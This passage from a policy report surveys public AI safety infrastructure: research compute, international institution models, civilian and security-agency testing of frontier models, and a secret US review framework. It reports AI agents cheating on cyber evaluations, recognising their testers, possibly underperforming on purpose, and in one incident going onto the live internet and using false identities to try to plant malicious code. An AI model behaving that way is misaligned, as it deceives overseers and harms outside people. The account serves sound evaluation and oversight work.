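| Training Llama 3.1, largest version | 30.84 million | 78 days |
| Training Grok 4 (estimate) | about 400 million | 2.8 years |

Matching the compute used to train Grok 4 would take about 2,000 of the largest awards. However, most safety research doesn't involve training a frontier model. Even the small award would run eight H100s for two months, enough to run a large open-weight model many thousands of times and examine what happens inside it. Experiments on training itself are harder. A researcher who suspects that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive can test the idea on a small model, but may never learn whether the result holds at the scale where it matters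 most.

### The national laboratories

Of the American bodies, DOE's 17 national laboratories come closest to frontier scale, and all but one are FFRDCs. Outside scientists can already use some of their largest machines, including Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne near Chicago. The main programme, INCITE, awards up to 60% of the time on these computers through an annual competition. Specialists review the proposals, and winners pay nothing as long as they publish their results. Companies that want to keep their findings private generally pay the full cost of using DOE facilities.

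In October 2025 DOE announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help it build Solstice, a machine at Argonne with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. That is six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, and each is considerably faster. If even a small part of Solstice went to safety research, academics could run training experiments that are now out of their reach. But the companies helping to build it will expect to use it too, and the laboratories have another large task under the Genesis Mission.

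The laboratories can also keep a model secure. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from three weapons laboratories. The model was for scientific and security work, not research into its own faults, but the agreement showed that a developer will put a valuable model on a government machine if it trusts the machine's protection. Security agencies also use the laboratories for classified tests of models' weapons-related knowledge.

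Oak Ridge National Laboratory has had a centre for AI security research since 2023. The centre studies how attackers can manipulate AI systems, but its specialists cannot join AI Forge's university teams because AI Forge bars national laboratory staff.

### A CERN for AI

Several governments together could build a larger facility than any one of them would pay for. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve countries founded in 1954. By mid-2025 it had 25 members. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, usually one from government and one scientist, and has one vote however much it pays. According to *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024), the council normally seeks consensus even where the rules allow a majority decision. Members contribute in proportion to national income, averaged over three years,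 and have no guarantee that CERN will spend the money in their own country. The founding treaty rules out military work. Some members closed their national physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to CERN.

People who call for a "CERN for AI" want quite different things. Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for a civilian project that would eventually lead the world in AI capabilities. A small but growing group of companies and countries would begin by designing secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety and agree on a plan for building systems far more intelligent than people. They would build those systems and distribute smaller versions around the world only after completing these steps.

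Brundage puts security first because otherwise a thief could take whatever the project built. He also argues that the best safety and security engineers now help only one company each, and that a project with a long lead would have time to slow down when it found a problem. He adds that everyone should share in the benefits and control of advanced AI because everyone bears its risk. He admits that the idea lacks a detailed plan that would suit the interests of companies and governments.

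The hardest part of a joint AI project is gaining a large enough lead. The project gains time for safety only if it is well ahead of everyone else, and to get it there, the companies now in front would have to give up their advantage. CERN's founders did not have to persuade a private company with a better accelerator to join.

Stanford Social Innovation Review suggested a more open version, a public language model for civic institutions, built by an international consortium. Chatham House considers an institution that would study safety instead of building the most powerful models. It could develop shared tests and auditing tools, and give researchers from poorer countries access to computers. This would be cheaper and easier to start than Brundage's project, but the institution would depend on companies for access to the models it most needed to examine. Copying those models to a central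 laboratory would create another place from which they could be stolen. Chatham House also doubts that technical work alone could address harms that appear only when people use a system, and it warns that the best safety research may require working alongside the engineers who build frontier models.

### A climate panel for AI

Frazier, a law professor, thinks governments are unlikely to pool their AI resources, because they see AI as a source of military and economic advantage. He prefers an organisation like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which runs no laboratories. Its authors review published research and write reports on what scientists know, and its 195 member governments approve the reports' summaries line by line.

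The IPCC's process is slow and thorough. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC selects from them for expertise and a range of backgrounds. Experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a second. For one part of the fifth assessment, 659 experts reviewed the first draft, and 800 experts and 26 governments reviewed the second. The whole assessment drew more than 142,000 comments. Frazier argues that governments are more likely to act on findings they helped to examine.

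Frazier is less impressed by how the panel pays for its work. About 25 countries contribute voluntarily, and in 2017 the US withdrew $2 million, nearly half the annual operating budget. The experts who write the assessments are unpaid, and many find the work exhausting even though assessments are six or seven years apart. An AI panel would have to report much more often, and Frazier expects it would have to pay its experts, who have lucrative alternatives.

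Two organisations now do much of what he wanted. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, UK AISI provides the secretariat, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries and several international organisations nominated its advisory panel. It appeared in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between, which is much faster than the IPCC. The experts have the final say over the text, which protects it from political bargaining but means no government has formally accepted its conclusions.

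The UN General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions, serve in a personal capacity and write an annual assessment for a UN meeting on AI governance. They can claim a broader mandate than Bengio's group, although the US voted against their appointment in February 2026. Both groups depend largely on research that others have published. Neither can make a developer disclose a dangerous behaviour it has found in its own model, and neither has the computers to look for that behaviour independently.

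### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project combined most of these arrangements. It involved large public laboratories and several countries, shared its data, and had a private rival. It began in 1990 with the goal of reading the roughly three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years.

DOE proposed the Human Genome Project in the mid-1980s, to the surprise of many biologists. Its predecessors had studied the effects of radiation on genes since the 1940s, and its Los Alamos laboratory already kept a database of DNA sequences. DOE also had experience with large projects, while NIH mainly funded individual scientists. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes those scientists' strong objections. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that the work would take 100 years, and others feared that it would take their grant money. NIH hesitated until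 a senator introduced a bill to put DOE in charge. Both agencies received money for the 1988 fiscal year, and NIH eventually spent more than twice as much as DOE. Three former heads of DOE's biology programme wrote this history, so it may be generous to their department, but its account of NIH's reluctance fits the record.

DOE concentrated on technology and computing, and NIH on medical uses. Small laboratories did much of the early mapping, but by the late 1990s the agencies had moved most of the sequencing to a few large centres with automated machines. Five of them produced most of the draft: the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, Washington University in St Louis, Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, DOE's Joint Genome Institute in California and the Sanger Centre in England, which the Wellcome Trust, a charity, paid for. Fifteen other groups contributed, and the work involved six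 countries.

At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the leading laboratories and their funders agreed to release DNA sequences longer than about 1,000 letters into public databases, preferably within 24 hours. Scientists normally keep their data private until they have published a paper, so this went against their career interests. Laboratories followed the rule largely because the main funders made it a condition of their grants.

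Celera, a company led by the biologist Craig Venter, entered the field in 1998 and promised to sequence the human genome within three years. The public project was breaking the genome into large pieces, mapping them and then sequencing each one. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and used powerful computers to put the fragments back in order. The public laboratories brought forward their deadline, and the two sides announced drafts together at the White House in June 2000. *Notes from a Revolution* credits the rivalry with producing an earlier and better result.

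The competition was uneven, because Celera could use the public data every day while restricting access to its own. Leading public scientists later argued that Celera's version of the genome had relied heavily on theirs, which the company disputed. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on the genes they covered by 20 to 30%, compared with similar genes in the public domain.

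The public genome project declared its work complete in April 2003, two years early, although about 8% of the genome was not finished until 2022. The project cost $3.8 billion, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, which also cites a return of $141 for every dollar invested. That estimate counted most of the later genomics industry as a result of the project, and it came from a study funded by the charitable foundation of a company that sold sequencing equipment.

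James Watson, who first led the NIH side, promised in 1988 to spend part of the budget on the ethical, legal and social implications of the research. NIH set aside about 3% at first and later 5%, while DOE set aside somewhat less. This gave studies of privacy, discrimination and genetic testing steady funding that did not depend on scandals.

Critics objected that scholars were taking money from the programme they were supposed to examine, and some joked that it mainly created jobs for bioethicists. A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no reliable way to turn its findings into policy. The programme's working group was meant to advise the agencies as well as guide research. Its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 after disputes over the group's independence, and the agencies replaced the group the following year. Congress did not pass a general law against genetic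 discrimination in health insurance and employment until 2008, five years after the project ended.

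## Testing by civilian institutes

Computers and secure rooms help a government examine a frontier model only if its staff know how to do it. In June 2023 the British ministry responsible for AI had one AI researcher. By May 2024 its new institute had more than 30, according to UK AISI (2024). In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government justified founding the institute by arguing that governments could not make effective AI policy without understanding AI much better.

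The US institute began with a similar purpose, but a new administration changed its priorities. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The office, which has since become CAISSI, still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also compares American models with foreign ones. It did nearly all its published testing as CAISI. The British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025.

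### From the agreement to the published result

Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model, so a pre-release test begins with a negotiated agreement. The institute and the developer have to settle who will see the model, how long the testers will have and how to protect confidential information. The US institute signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and gained access to their major new models before and after release.

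The version of a model that testers need depends on what they are testing. A model with its usual safeguards may refuse to explain how to break into a network, and testers can't tell from the refusal whether it knows how. Developers therefore often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. To find out how well the safeguards work, testers need the version that customers will get, which they try to trick into answering. Testers with only one version may miss a dangerous ability behind a refusal, or report a danger that the finished product reliably blocks.

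Next, the institute chooses its tasks. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, recommends starting with a specific route to harm. If the worry is a novice attempting something dangerous, testers should use prompts a novice would write, perhaps taken from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. Testers also need to cover the whole route, because a model that is poor at one kind of hacking may be good at another. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so the institute uses a harmless substitute and asks specialists whether it is a fair one.

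UK AISI uses four main methods. The cheapest is a large set of questions that a computer can mark. Another is to give the model tools and a long task, such as finding hidden text, or a "flag", in a computer system. Specialists can also question the model, either about fixed steps in a crime or with an open-ended goal. The most expensive method is a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others with ordinary tools such as internet search. This comes closest to measuring the danger from misuse, since a model that recites textbook chemistry may add little to what a search engine provides.

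UK AISI has little time to test a model before release, so it tries to use slower, more labour-intensive methods only where quick tests give cause for concern. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of hand-designed attacks and some expert questioning, while a large jump in ability leads to several weeks of full expert work. In 2024 UK AISI described this as an ideal it was still working towards. It did not know how often the quick tests missed a danger that the slower ones would have caught.

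During the test, staff try to get the model's best performance, since a determined criminal would do the same. They vary the prompts, supply software tools and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. They must keep the tasks used for this tuning separate from those used for scoring, or they will overestimate the model's ability. They then compare its results with those of people or earlier models. Another AI model often marks the longer answers following experts' instructions, and human experts mark some of them too so the institute can check the AI's marking.

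Test scores have become harder to trust because of how models behave during testing. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer without breaking into the target gets a high score without showing the skill being tested, and testers may discover this only by reading the record of what it did. In another experiment, an AI agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name, even though the institute had tried to hide the agent's location. An agent that knows who is testing it could deliberately do badly or behave better than usual.

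The institute reports its findings to the developer, who decides what to fix. In July 2025 CAISI tested an OpenAI agent that could operate websites for a user. It found two previously unknown flaws that let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user elsewhere. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. Software companies routinely fix such flaws, and OpenAI had no reason to resist. A dangerous ability that a model learned throughout its training is much harder to remove, so the developer may have to add filters or delay the product.

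Institutes publish their results at the end of the testing process, if they publish them at all. The American and British institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December. Both models were already on sale by then, so customers could not have used the pre-release results to decide whether to wait. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* found that the British institute had published only two detailed evaluations, though it had also tested 22 models that it did not name. All 22 were vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The British institute has since published more results for named models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest.

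Civilian institutes depend most on a developer's goodwill at the beginning and end of testing. A developer can decline to sign an agreement, provide a weaker version of the model, allow too few days for testing or ignore the findings. The institute chooses the tasks and marks the answers, but it cannot test a version it never received. When it reports on one model, it also has to consider its access to the next. Anyone can test open-weight models without permission, but only after their release, which is irreversible. UK AISI said in 2024 that the science was too young for an independent test, even a full one, to certify a model as safe.

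### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

On 5 May 2026 CAISI extended this arrangement to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Five leading American developers had now agreed to testing. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI cannot require developers to make them. On the same day, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

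By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a considerable amount of work for a young office. Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased, so CAISI had seen abilities before the public knew they existed. But NIST did not list the evaluations, and outsiders cannot tell how many led to repairs or how many important models were released without being evaluated.

CAISI's own staff could not do this work alone. Few AI specialists know what would help someone build a radiological weapon, and those who do usually work for other agencies. In November 2024 the US institute set up a task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to bring them together. Its founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and included the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories. NIST's *U.S.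 AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, updated in May 2026, says that more than ten agencies now take part. Members develop tests and can join evaluations, and the agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

Readers of CAISI's published work learn far more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of the American models that CAISI sees before release. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models including Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. Such evaluations help companies choose between models, and publishing them is politically easier than publishing an American company's weaknesses.

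### A simulated break-in

For one of its cyber tests, UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Earlier tests mostly measured separate skills, but this one also measures whether a model can keep going when each step depends on the last.

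In April 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview access to the network and instructed it to attack. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so, and averaged 22 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises in finding hidden flags. Before April 2025 no model had completed any of them.

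Other models soon followed. The table shows how many of ten attempts ended in a complete takeover.

| Model | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the table cannot rank models with similar results. The later version of Mythos Preview provided stronger evidence of progress on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version had failed every time. UK AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change notably between versions of the same product. A pre-release test can therefore become out of date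 before the release if the developer keeps training the model after submitting it for testing.

The simulation is too easy to attack in some ways. It has no active defenders and little of the protective software that a well-run company would install, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. The results may also understate the model's ability. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could have let the model continue.

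The British and American governments had a chance to test Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before anyone could download it. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The joint assessment came out in July, despite a halt to CAISI's public reports that began in June. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the model completed the attack after the evaluators gave it initial access to the network. In a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while leading American models did so in 20 of them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

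The gap between open and closed models gives governments a little time to prepare. Earlier in July, UK AISI estimated that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On that estimate, when testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, companies and public services have perhaps half a year to improve their defences before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

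### When a test reached the live internet

The same month, one of UK AISI's own tests went wrong. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it and the models needed to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents went beyond the simulated network and took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

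In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using false identities to try to persuade its maintainer, who refused. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

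The institute had made some of these actions more likely. A mistake in the instructions for some runs made the task appear impossible by the intended route, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The institute also had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which OpenAI emphasised in its account too. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The institute acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It is still unclear how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

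UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and to limit where an agent can go. The institute is adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a run, and it checks more carefully that each task has a legitimate solution. It also planned a review by METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. In October it reported on its new security measures, with some work still to do.

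Private testers have had similar problems. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber evaluations that an outside company had built. The testers had told Claude it had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it one. Anthropic searched its records of other tests, including 9.2 million that it had Claude review, and found no further cases as serious. NIST has since published practices for preparing for such incidents during training and evaluation.

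These changes make it harder to measure what a model can do. Without internet access, a model may fail at a task that a real attacker could use it to complete, which would lead testers to underestimate it. Testers can build a convincing imitation of the internet instead, but that costs more, and a model may recognise that it is fake. UK AISI has used simulation to study the behaviour that caused the July incident. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

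### Why institutes get different scores

Most countries cannot afford to test every important model, so they have an interest in sharing results. They can do so only if two institutes testing the same model get roughly the same result. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco.

For the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which they could download. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text. Seemingly minor differences in method affected the results. For example, one team may let a model reason at length while another asks for an immediate answer, or a strict marker may reject a correct answer because it is in the wrong format.

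Singapore led a second exercise, which tested safeguards in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Automatic scores did not always match human ones. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, so a government that tests only in English could approve safeguards that fail in languages many of its citizens use.

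In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, covering fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Agents are harder to compare because they take many steps, and a small difference in an early step can change all the later ones. UK AISI later found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent could use changed its measured ability and how fast the field appeared to be improving. Two institutes could therefore disagree about a model only because one stopped the test sooner.

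The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practices. Its exercises have done more to improve methods than to establish which models are dangerous. Improving methods first is reasonable, because a shared warning has little value if each government can attribute the result to another's test settings.

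### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST had solved much of this problem for face recognition, a simpler technology. The US government has tested face recognition programs since the 1990s, and NIST has accepted new ones continuously since 2017. Developers anywhere can enter for free. A developer adapts its program to NIST's specification, tries it on sample images and sends NIST an encrypted copy. NIST checks that the program gives the same answers on its own computers, then runs it on millions of photographs that the developer never sees. The photographs come from sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police records.

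A face recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more true matches but also more false matches between strangers. NIST compares how many true matches the programs miss at the same rate of false matches, so a developer cannot improve its ranking just by lowering the threshold. NIST publishes the results under the developers' names.

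The rankings gave companies a reason to enter the tests and a score to beat. In 2018 NIST reported that the best programs failed in 0.2% of searches of a large database, compared with 4% in 2014. Advances in machine learning caused most of the improvement, but the tests let buyers see which companies had achieved it.

In December 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published a study of demographic differences in face recognition. They tested 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. When comparing two photographs, many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Several programs from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggested that the training photographs mattered. Some of the most accurate programs for searching databases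 had no detectable gap in false matches, which was evidence that vendors could avoid the problem.

NIST went on to publish demographic results for individual programs, so vendors could no longer rely on a good average. The study's effect on their products is hard to separate from the effects of other criticism and better technology. The clearest evidence that public comparison works comes from a smaller audit. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' programs for identifying gender. A year later Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three had greatly reduced their errors for darker-skinned women, and that two companies outside the original audit performed worse.

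NIST cannot ban a program, but others can use its test results. In 2022 Virginia required any face recognition program used by its police to have reached 98% accuracy in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. Testing remained voluntary for other purposes. Amazon did not enter its program in the 2019 study and said its cloud service did not suit NIST's procedure.

Frontier models present Amazon's difficulty on a much larger scale. Their developers will rarely send the weights to a testing agency, so the agency usually has to send its test questions to the developer's computers and rely on the developer's promise to keep them secret. The answers are also harder to mark than face matches, which are either right or wrong, because experts can disagree about whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. A frontier model may also detect that it is being tested, or contact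 a stranger on the internet in order to pass, which a face recognition program cannot do.

AI developers also have less commercial incentive to submit their products for testing than face recognition vendors do. Buyers of face recognition want accuracy, so a good ranking brings in business. Few customers choose a chatbot because it can't help a bioterrorist, and a published ranking of hacking ability might attract people who want to carry out cyberattacks. An AI institute could rank safeguards with less risk, provided it kept the successful attacks confidential.

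Using sealed data may be the easiest part to copy. NIST says it is launching a programme to give researchers a sequestered environment for evaluations, and that CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software that lets one organisation test another's model or data without either revealing its secrets.

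## Testing by security agencies

NIST keeps the photographs in its face recognition tests secret but publishes its scoring method. In tests of weapons knowledge, the scoring method may have to be secret too. Grading a model's answer about building a nuclear bomb requires knowing which designs work, and American law treats that information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private person with no access to government files. A developer that questioned its own model thoroughly on the subject might end up with material it had no right to hold, and without cleared staff it couldn't tell a workable design from a plausible mistake.

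The case for secrecy is weaker for other weapons. Ordinary scientific journals contain much of the knowledge behind chemical and biological weapons. Governments hold the rest, such as what past state programmes learned by trial and error and which purchases the security services watch. In cyber security, CAISI and UK AISI do a good deal of unclassified testing, but intelligence agencies also know of software flaws that the makers have not found. The agencies can test whether a model discovers the same flaws, but publishing that test would reveal the flaws to criminals.

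Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the method. UK AISI found that models had cheated in its cyber tests, and it could warn other testers. A classified test may have the same fault, but far fewer people could notice it. Independent researchers cannot repeat the test, and a developer that disputes its score may not learn what the test measured.

### Nuclear risk: NNSA and Anthropic

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, announced a joint safeguard in August 2025 after working together for over a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). According to the announcement, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), nuclear information is so sensitive that a private company would struggle to evaluate the risks alone.

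According to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* (2025), NNSA staff first attacked Claude in a secure environment to see what they could get out of it. Anthropic, NNSA and the national laboratories then used the results to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. It should flag someone trying to design a weapon but not a student asking how a reactor works.

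NNSA supplied a list of signs that a conversation is dangerous, without having to give Anthropic any weapon designs. Anthropic supplied the model and a place to use the finished classifier. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, they tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, and NNSA confirmed whether it had judged them correctly. Because the prompts were invented, Anthropic did not have to give NNSA its users' messages.

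Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing, or about a dozen mistakes on 300 prompts. That figure does not separate missed threats from false alarms, and the difference matters because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is innocent. If half the test prompts were harmless and the classifier flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 20,000 in a million innocent conversations. Tests on real traffic are therefore more informative, and Anthropic said early data from its own service suggested the classifier worked well.

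The classifier protects only the service that runs it. Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, extended secret testing to the cyber abilities of frontier models. The order gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up the scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure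 Security Agency (CISA).

| Task | Who does it | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Write a classified benchmark of cyber abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA, after consulting White House officials and NIST | What the benchmark measures |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, after consulting CISA, the War Department and two White House officials | The threshold itself, which is secret |
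| Give the government access for up to 30 days | The developer, if it chooses | Any minimum period |
| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | The developer and the government together | The criteria for choosing them |

The order counts the 30 days back from the developer's planned release to trusted partners. Press reports usually describe them as a period before public release, but the public may have to wait longer. The partners are meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. If a new model can find flaws that people have missed for years, defenders gain from using it first. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, and it sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

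The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as a source of such powers, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. The administration restricted two of Anthropic's models under export-control law in the same month.

The scheme covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of other gaps if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models narrowly or if the review is too short to find the danger. The order also provides no new money, so agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets. A government store of sensitive details about the best models would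 also be a target for spies.

The NSA has an additional conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. A flaw that a new model finds in widely used software is worth repairing, but an intelligence agency can use it until it is repaired. The order's clearinghouse favours repair, but outsiders cannot confirm that the NSA passes on everything it finds.

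### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order makes the benchmark secret but does not classify the framework, which is supposed to contain the rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

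Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went through the framework with officials on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy favours the largest developers. A small company that has not seen the rules cannot plan a release around them.

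*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that it exempts open-weight models. If so, the exemption will matter only once an open-weight model is good enough at hacking to cross the policy's threshold, since weaker models would not be covered anyway. A review before release would then be especially valuable, because released weights cannot be recalled.

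The framework was still secret on 6 October, nearly a month after CBS News had pointed out its absence, and Democrats in Congress were pressing for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). By then the government had reviewed at least one important model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, confirmed that the review took place before Astra's release in September and called the process productive (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*). Astra was an obvious candidate because it was the first model that OpenAI itself rated as having critical cyber abilities. Outsiders can conclude from Altman's account that a leading developer will take part voluntarily, but can learn little about how well the examiners did their job.

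In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

CAISI stopped publishing because officials wanted a pause while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The government could avoid this loss of public information by publishing the names of the models it has tested, the general method and the rules for companies, while keeping dangerous questions and successful attacks secret.

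### How Britain divides the work

In Britain, UK AISI, a civilian body within the science ministry, runs the evaluations. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, contributes its knowledge of real attacks. The NCSC handles serious cyber incidents, assesses what hostile states and criminals can do and advises organisations on their defences. This experience means it can help testers choose realistic tasks and judge whether a model's success would matter outside the laboratory. The ministry promised closer work with the NCSC when it renamed the institute. UK AISI and the NCSC also work together through the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership with universities and other government bodies that Britain announced in November 2024.

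The British arrangement allows UK AISI to publish results and describe its methods while the NCSC keeps its intelligence secret. In the American scheme, the NSA sets the threshold, and the other departments must consult several bodies, including NIST, a civilian agency. Neither UK AISI nor the NCSC has explained in much detail how the British tests use classified knowledge, so in Britain too the public can check only part of the work.

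British testers' access to American models also depends on US consent. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes the report to Politico, whose sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested Astra before its release, so the policy may only have required it to wait until the US tests were finished. But Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without giving access to any organisation outside the US. Even if access is only delayed, an ally that receives a model days before release has little time for anything beyond automated tests.

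### Outside assessors

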